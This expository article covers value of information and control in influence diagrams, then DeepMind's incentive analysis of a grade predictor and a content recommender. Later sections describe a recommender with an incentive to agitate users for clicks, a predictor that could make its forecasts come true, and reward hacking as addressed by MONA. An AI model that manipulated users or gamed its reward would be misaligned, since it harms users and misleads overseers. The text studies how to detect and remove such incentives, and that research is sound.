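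The same method works for variables that nobody can observe directly. Someone deciding whether to smoke cannot first find out whether they will get lung cancer, but Heckerman and Shachter imagine a test of how susceptible the person's lung tissue is to smoke. Such a test is worth at most as much as knowing the mapping variable that describes how cancer would respond to smoking.

The value of knowing how each patient would respond to treatment differs between the two mixtures of patients in the treatment problem, although no trial can distinguish the mixtures. If the treatment hurts nobody and costs nothing, this knowledge is worthless because the doctor can treat everyone. If it hurts 20% of patients, knowing who they are lets the doctor avoid treating them, which raises the recovery rate from 70% to 90%.

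### Do, control and revelation

Information changes what the decision maker knows about a variable, while control changes the variable itself. James Matheson used influence diagrams to value both in 1990. Explanations of control usually imagine a wizard who can change how an uncertain variable behaves, and ask how much to pay him. Shachter and Heckerman distinguish the value of do from the value of control. The value of do is the gain from forcing a variable to one fixed value, whatever values its parents take. The value of control is the gain from choosing how the variable responds to its parents, which means setting its mapping variable. The value of control is at least as high as the value of do, because a fixed value is one possible response.

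Howard suggested a measure called the value of revelation for cases where intervening is implausible. It is how much better off the decision maker would be if she learned that the variable had taken its most favourable value without her intervening. It is not a price, because she cannot buy a guarantee that the news will be favourable.

Suppose the wizard could prevent the pathological state in every patient. Ten percent would still have the disease, and the physician would do best to treat no one, for an expected utility of .10 × 1 + .90 × 10 = 9.1. The value of do is therefore 9.1 − 7.988 = 1.112. The value of control is the same, because no other rule does better. The next best rule, making the pathological state occur in exactly the patients with the disease, gives 9.0.

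Preventing P is thus worth less than the 1.292 gained by knowing whether a patient has it, because P is evidence about D. A physician who knows P treats everyone who has it, and more than a third of those patients have the disease. If nobody has P, she can no longer use it to decide whom to treat, and every patient with the disease goes untreated.

Learning that a patient does not have P is better than either. It lowers the probability of disease from 10% to 2.5% and raises the expected utility to 9.771, a gain of 1.783. Learning that he does have P would lower the expected utility to 7.488, a loss of 0.500. Weighting the gain and the loss by their probabilities, .785 × 1.783 − .215 × 0.500, gives 1.292 again, the value of clairvoyance.

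Forcing the symptom S to be present or absent makes it useless as a signal, so the physician loses the 0.048 that it was worth. But if the wizard could make S occur in exactly the patients with P, seeing S would be as good as knowing P, so control of S would be worth 1.292.

Shachter and Heckerman make this point with a sales forecast that a company sees before it decides how much stock to hold. The company learns nothing about real demand by forcing the forecast to read "highest demand". It wants a better forecast, and the best one possible is worth as much as clairvoyance about demand. Shachter and Heckerman put the value of do at zero here, but forcing a forecast that was of any use does harm. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook has an example in *The Value of Information and Control*, where someone must decide whether to call the fire brigade. Controlling smoke without knowing whether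 there is a fire lowers the best expected utility from −22.6 to −23.2, because smoke is then no longer a warning of fire.

Income tax shows the difference between do and revelation. Not having to pay tax would be pleasant, but learning that you will owe none may mean you have lost your job. Shachter and Heckerman treat setting the tax rate as control, because the rate determines the tax for each income. For someone who only wants more disposable income, control is worth no more than do, because the best tax is zero at every income.

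The three measures are equal if the variable has no parents, or if its parents affect the value only through the variable (more exactly, if the variable d-separates them from the value). For example, if exposure to a disease affects health only by causing infection, then do, control and revelation have the same value for infection. P does not meet this condition because its parent, D, also has an arrow to the utility. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is why do and control could still be equal for P.

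Definitions of control also differ in what the decision maker knows when setting the variable. Poole and Mackworth normally assume that the decision maker sees the values of the variable's parents before setting it and remembers them later. Under that definition, the physician would see whether each patient had D before setting P, and could reach an expected utility of 10. Control of P would then be worth 2.012 instead of 1.112, but part of the 2.012 is the value of knowing D. Anyone quoting a value of control should say which definition they are using.

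### What the utilities must mean

The disease has no parents, so its values of do, control and revelation are all 1.612. The wizard should force it to "present", which taken literally means that the physician should pay to make every patient ill. She would then treat them all, for an expected utility of .80 × 10 + .20 × 8 = 9.6.

The fault is in the utilities. Shenoy gives a treated patient with both the disease and the pathological state a score of 10, the same as a healthy patient left alone. This does no harm when the only question is whom to treat, because the physician's choice does not affect which condition a patient has. Adding 5 points to both the treated and untreated scores for a given condition would change neither the best policy nor the value of any information. But comparisons between conditions matter when the wizard can choose the condition. A utility table can therefore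 be good enough to value information and still give absurd values for control. The values of controlling P depend on the same comparisons, so a real clinic would need to check those comparisons before paying for prevention.

### Side effects and imperfect interventions

These values of control assume that the wizard changes only what he was asked to change. Shachter and Heckerman recall W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for money and gets it through the death of his son. He had valued the wish as if it would affect only his wealth, but it also affected his family's safety. A more ordinary example is a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. The analyst can account for such side effects by drawing an arrow from the intervention to everything it affects and solving the revised diagram. If a drug that prevented P did more than 1.112 points of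 harm per patient on average, the physician would be better off without it, even if it were free.

In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, David and James Matheson (2005) treat observing and controlling as two kinds of intervention on a decision problem, and call an intervention "pure" if it has no side effects. They give each intervention a quality between 0 and 1, partly because a perfect intervention can be very valuable when a slightly imperfect one is not. The symptom, for example, is an imperfect test for P. It is present in 70% of patients with P and absent in 80% of those without, but to a physician with no other information it is worth only 0.048, less than 4% of the 1.34 that a perfect test would be worth.

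### Computing the values

Computing each of these values requires solving two diagrams, one for the original problem and one for the changed problem. For information and for do, the second diagram is usually not much harder to solve than the first. For control it can be much harder, because the analyst must search over every way the variable could respond to its parents. A variable with three values and four three-valued parents has 3⁸¹ (about 4 × 10³⁸) possible responses.

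Sometimes the analyst can avoid the full search by finding the best choice for each case separately. With ten incomes and five possible taxes, finding the best tax for each income takes 50 comparisons instead of nearly ten million. This shortcut fails when the variable is a signal for a later decision. Having the symptom appear in patients with P is useful only if it does not also appear in patients without P, so the analyst has to consider both groups together.

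The value of information can also be hard to compute when the possible actions vary continuously, such as how thick to make a flood wall. The analyst then has to find the best action for each thing she might learn, often from a limited number of simulations. Friedl (2026) approximates these best actions by smoothing over the samples. The method performs well on engineering test cases but needs relatively many samples.

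Medical researchers use the value of information to plan studies. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) criticises conventional clinical trials for focusing on error rates in hypothesis tests when someone must use the results to make a decision. For a decision maker, recruiting more patients is worthwhile only if their results could change what doctors do and the expected benefit exceeds the cost of continuing.

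An analyst can skip the calculation when the graph alone shows that the value of information or the value of control must be zero. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and colleagues give graphical tests for both and prove that the tests are complete.

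## DeepMind's incentive analysis of a grade predictor and a content recommender

In *Agent Incentives*, which combines preprints from 2019 and 2020, Everitt and colleagues use influence diagrams to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training makes it very good at its task. Such diagrams are usually used to advise a decision maker. Here, the decision node stands for the system's output, such as a predicted grade or a choice of posts, and the utility node stands for the score that training maximises.

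This kind of prediction requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings. The preprint *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. For example, knowing the rules of chess is enough to predict that a strong chess program will often try to capture the opponent's queen.

### What a graph can show

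In Everitt and colleagues' causal influence diagrams, every arrow follows the causal structure of the environment. A structural causal influence model also gives each variable a random disturbance, independent of the others, and gives every variable except the decision a function that determines its value from its parents and its disturbance. Choosing a policy supplies the decision's function and completes the model. The model then consists of structural equations like Pearl's, and one can ask counterfactual questions about any variable. Researchers have since used these diagrams for other problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

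Whether a system has an incentive depends on the particular functions and probabilities in its model. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model that fits the graph has it. The graph alone can therefore rule out an incentive or show that it is possible, but cannot show that it is present. A graphical test is sound if no model has the incentive when the graph fails the test, and complete if some model has it whenever the graph passes. Improving on a sound and complete test requires information beyond the graph.

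### The grade predictor

A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. It wants accurate predictions but does not want to treat students differently because of their gender or race. In this invented example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of her education, and her education affects her university grade. Gender affects none of these. The graph has the chain race → high school → education → grade → accuracy. Information links run from the predictor's two inputs, gender and high school, to the prediction, and an arrow runs from the prediction to accuracy.

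The test for value of information uses d-separation. Let D be the decision, Pa(D) the observations it can depend on, and U the utility nodes downstream of D. An observation X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X},

which means that X is d-separated from U given the decision and the other observations. Otherwise X is requisite. To test a variable that the system does not observe and the decision does not affect, one first adds an information link from it to the decision.

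High school is requisite because it is connected to accuracy through education and grade. Gender is nonrequisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives a graph called the minimal reduction. At least one optimal policy uses only the links that remain, so the predictor can ignore gender without losing accuracy.

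Race has no value of information either, because the high school would still block the path from race to accuracy if we added a link from race to the prediction. But a different race could have led to a different school and therefore a different prediction. Everitt and colleagues introduce the response incentive to capture this. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that forcing the variable to another value would change the decision in at least some circumstances. A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. There is such a path from race, through high school, but none from gender.

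Suppose there are two equally large racial groups of students, A and B, and two schools, Hill and Lake. Hill takes 80% of group A and 30% of group B, and Lake takes the rest. Hill's students average 70 at university and Lake's average 60, whatever their race. A predictor that minimises squared error will predict 70 for students from Hill and 60 for students from Lake. Knowing their race would not improve these predictions. But some group B students at Lake would have gone to Hill if they had belonged to group A, and their predicted grade would then have been 70.

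If the university hides the school from the predictor, the best prediction is 65.5 for everyone, so race no longer affects it. But race would now be useful to know. With race as an input, the predictor would give 68 to group A and 63 to group B, which would reduce the mean squared error by 6.25. Hiding the school has reversed both results:

| | Value of information for race | Response incentive on race |
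|---|---|---|
| School is an input | No | Yes |
| School is hidden | Yes | No |

The response incentive is closely related to counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a person's race or gender, along with everything that would have changed as a result, would not change the decision. Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be unfair in this sense only if the sensitive attribute is upstream of it. In the original design, both race and gender are upstream of the prediction, so it could be unfair by either. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Training for accuracy therefore encourages unfairness by race, but not by gender.

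Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the predictor. In our example, this raises the mean squared error by 24.75. With the high school hidden, knowing race would also improve the predictions, so unfairness could return if someone later added an input that correlated with race. They suggest checking the value of information to catch such problems early.

Whether the original predictor is unfair is debatable. Critics of counterfactual fairness argue that race may affect a decision through a variable that is reasonable to use, perhaps a student's high school. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) propose asking whether the system has an incentive to infer the sensitive attribute. They use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men but applied to more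 competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both base admission on the applicant's choice of department. The first wants to fit the right number of students into each department, while the second secretly uses the choice as a proxy for gender. Gender affects admission through the same path in both, but only the second university could gain by knowing an applicant's gender.

Carey and colleagues suggest combining the two tests, so that a system counts as having an incentive to be unfair only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. By this standard, neither version of the grade predictor would have such an incentive, including the one that gives lower predictions to students whose race led them to a worse school. The graph shows which test each design passes, but the university still has to decide which kind of fairness it wants.

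A response incentive can also be desirable. If a system has a shutdown button, its designers want every optimal policy to respond to it.

### The recommender

In the other example, an algorithm chooses a series of posts to show a user, and training rewards it for clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but not to change his opinions to get more clicks. The algorithm observes a model of the user's original opinions. His later opinions depend on his original ones and on the posts he is shown. The posts and his later opinions together determine the clicks.

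A graph admits positive value of control for a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to a utility node. Every variable in the recommender's graph meets this condition except the decision, to which the test does not apply. These include the user's original opinions, which the algorithm cannot change. Value of control is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it could not make that happen. The physician in the diagnosis problem would also have gained from controlling variables that her treatment could not change.

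The instrumental control incentive applies only to variables that the decision can affect. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility if the system follows its policy in every other respect but X takes the value X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision d for which

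E[U_{X_d} | Pa(D)] ≠ E[U | Pa(D)].

Under this incentive, the decision affects the utility through its effect on X. A graph admits the incentive if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to U.

For example, suppose that a user starts out calm, that a series of emotional posts makes him agitated, and that neutral posts leave him calm. His click rate depends on both his mood and the posts:

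| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional posts | 30% | 60% |
| Neutral posts | 40% | 50% |

Emotional posts get a click rate of 60%, compared with 40% for neutral posts, so the algorithm does best by showing emotional posts. If it showed them but the user's mood stayed as neutral posts would have left it, the rate would be only 30%. Emotional posts therefore get more clicks than neutral ones only because they change the user's mood. The difference between 60% and 30% means there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

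In the path from posts to opinions to clicks, designers can do little about the effect of posts on opinions, but they can change what they reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict what the user would click given his original opinions, and rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks. The user's later opinions then have no effect on the reward, so the incentive to control them disappears. The algorithm still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, and therefore to choose posts the user would like. In our example, it would now choose neutral posts, because the predicted click rate for a calm user is 40% for neutral posts and 30% for emotional ones.

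This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user. A click model trained on agitated users would predict 60% for emotional posts and 50% for neutral ones, and the algorithm would choose emotional posts again. One way to avoid this is to train the click model on people who have each seen only one post. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

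Sometimes designers can cut the other link. A question-answering system rewarded in training for correct predictions could make a prediction come true. For example, its forecast that a company will go bankrupt could frighten off investors. Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin for each question. Depending on the result, either people read the answer and the system gets no reward, or nobody reads the answer and the system is rewarded if the answer is correct. Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to show that the system then never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do so.

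A system can also change something without having an incentive to change it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalised the predicted-clicks idea by training a system to ignore any effects of its actions that pass through a protected part of the environment, such as the user's preferences. In their simulation, small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change preferences slowed their drift but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, so removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless.

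### What was new

The concepts of value of information and value of control were decades old, and researchers had proved in 1998 and 2001 that the information test was sound. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof that it is also complete. Completeness is difficult to prove because two variables can be dependent without the dependence affecting any decision, which a 1999 attempt had overlooked.

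For any graph that passes the test, the new proof shows how to build a model in which observing X is valuable. In the simplest case, X is a fair coin and the utility is 1 if the decision matches it and 0 otherwise. Observing X raises the best expected utility from 0.5 to 1. The construction is more complicated if arrowheads meet on the path from X to the utility. Suppose the decision must match a hidden coin, and another observation shows only whether X and the hidden coin landed the same way. Neither observation is useful alone, but together they reveal the hidden coin, so removing X lowers the best expected utility from 1 to 0.5.

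Shachter observed in 1986 that controlling a variable can have value only if the variable is upstream of the value node. The new control test is stricter because it first deletes nonrequisite links. In the grade predictor, gender is upstream of accuracy through the prediction, but controlling gender has no value because an optimal predictor can ignore it. The response incentive, the instrumental control incentive and their tests were new.

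### Why the arrows must be causal

Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition for a causal influence diagram constrains only how variables respond to decisions. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows that two diagrams can satisfy this condition and give the same probabilities under every policy but have different incentives.

Suppose the recommender's posts completely determine the user's opinion, and his opinion completely determines his clicks. The correct graph is posts → opinion → clicks. A graph with arrows from posts to both opinion and clicks would give the same probabilities. It would also satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's condition, because a decision always counts as a cause of whatever responds to it. But it has no path from posts to clicks through opinion, so the test would wrongly rule out an incentive to manipulate the user.

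The other problem is that when the decision affects neither of two variables, Heckerman and Shachter's condition allows an arrow between them to point either way, as in the diagnosis diagram. If the arrow in the grade predictor ran from high school to race, race would have no directed path to the prediction, and the test would show no response incentive. Only the information test avoids such errors, because it does not require causal arrows. Everitt, Fox and colleagues therefore say in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

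One can repair Heckerman and Shachter's diagrams by adding a decision that could change each variable. This raises the question of what decision could change a student's race, and whether it would change anything else about her. Everitt and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that the causal arrows are known. Their answer about race is therefore only as clear as the idea of changing someone's race without changing the rest of the graph.

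### Limits and later work

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a known graph, but argue that many causal relationships follow from how the designers build the system and its objective, and that the tests are simple enough to repeat on several plausible graphs. This is more convincing for the recommender's reward than for the effect of race on schooling, because designers choose the reward but would have to discover the effect.

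The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because the tests can be used without knowing the numbers. They admit that a graph can suggest incentives that a particular system lacks. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that variables connected in a graph are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and Everitt and colleagues expect a similar result for incentives. Even if it holds, many of the incentives a graph suggests could be too weak to matter.

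DeepMind's analysis assumes that the system follows an optimal policy, which the researchers concede is almost always unrealistic. They argue that behaviour should come closer to optimal as systems become more capable, so the optimal policy shows what a system is being pushed towards. The analysis is therefore more useful for identifying risky training objectives than for predicting what a particular trained model will do.

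The 2021 tests cover only one decision. This is enough for a system that makes separate predictions, or for choosing a whole policy at once. For a series of actions, an analyst can treat each action as a single decision and assume a policy for the later ones. *MONA* (2025) applies the instrumental control test this way to reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward without doing what its designers intended. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under the proposed training method, the reward for an action consists of an immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and the action has no control incentive over later states. This result requires that the approval not respond to what happens later, because otherwise the action could affect its own reward through those later states.

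van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extended the information test to several decisions. A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one does not depend on the rules used for earlier ones. No forgetting guarantees this, but some diagrams without it are soluble too. The test deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time until none is left. If a link from a chance variable survives, observing that variable is valuable in at least one model.

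The proof for a single decision does not carry over directly to several decisions, because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. For example, if the aim is to match a coin and the later decision maker sees the coin, the earlier one does not need to see it. van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by constructing a model in which each decision has its own task. They leave the tests for control and response with several decisions to future work.

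Diagrams that are not soluble are harder to analyse. Suppose one person sees how a coin landed and raises her left or right hand, and a second person, who sees only the hand, must guess heads or tails. The best guess depends on the first person's signalling rule. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study a test that Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim proposed in 2020 for such cases. They prove that one of its conditions for ruling out the value of an observation is necessary, but it is not known whether the whole test is complete.
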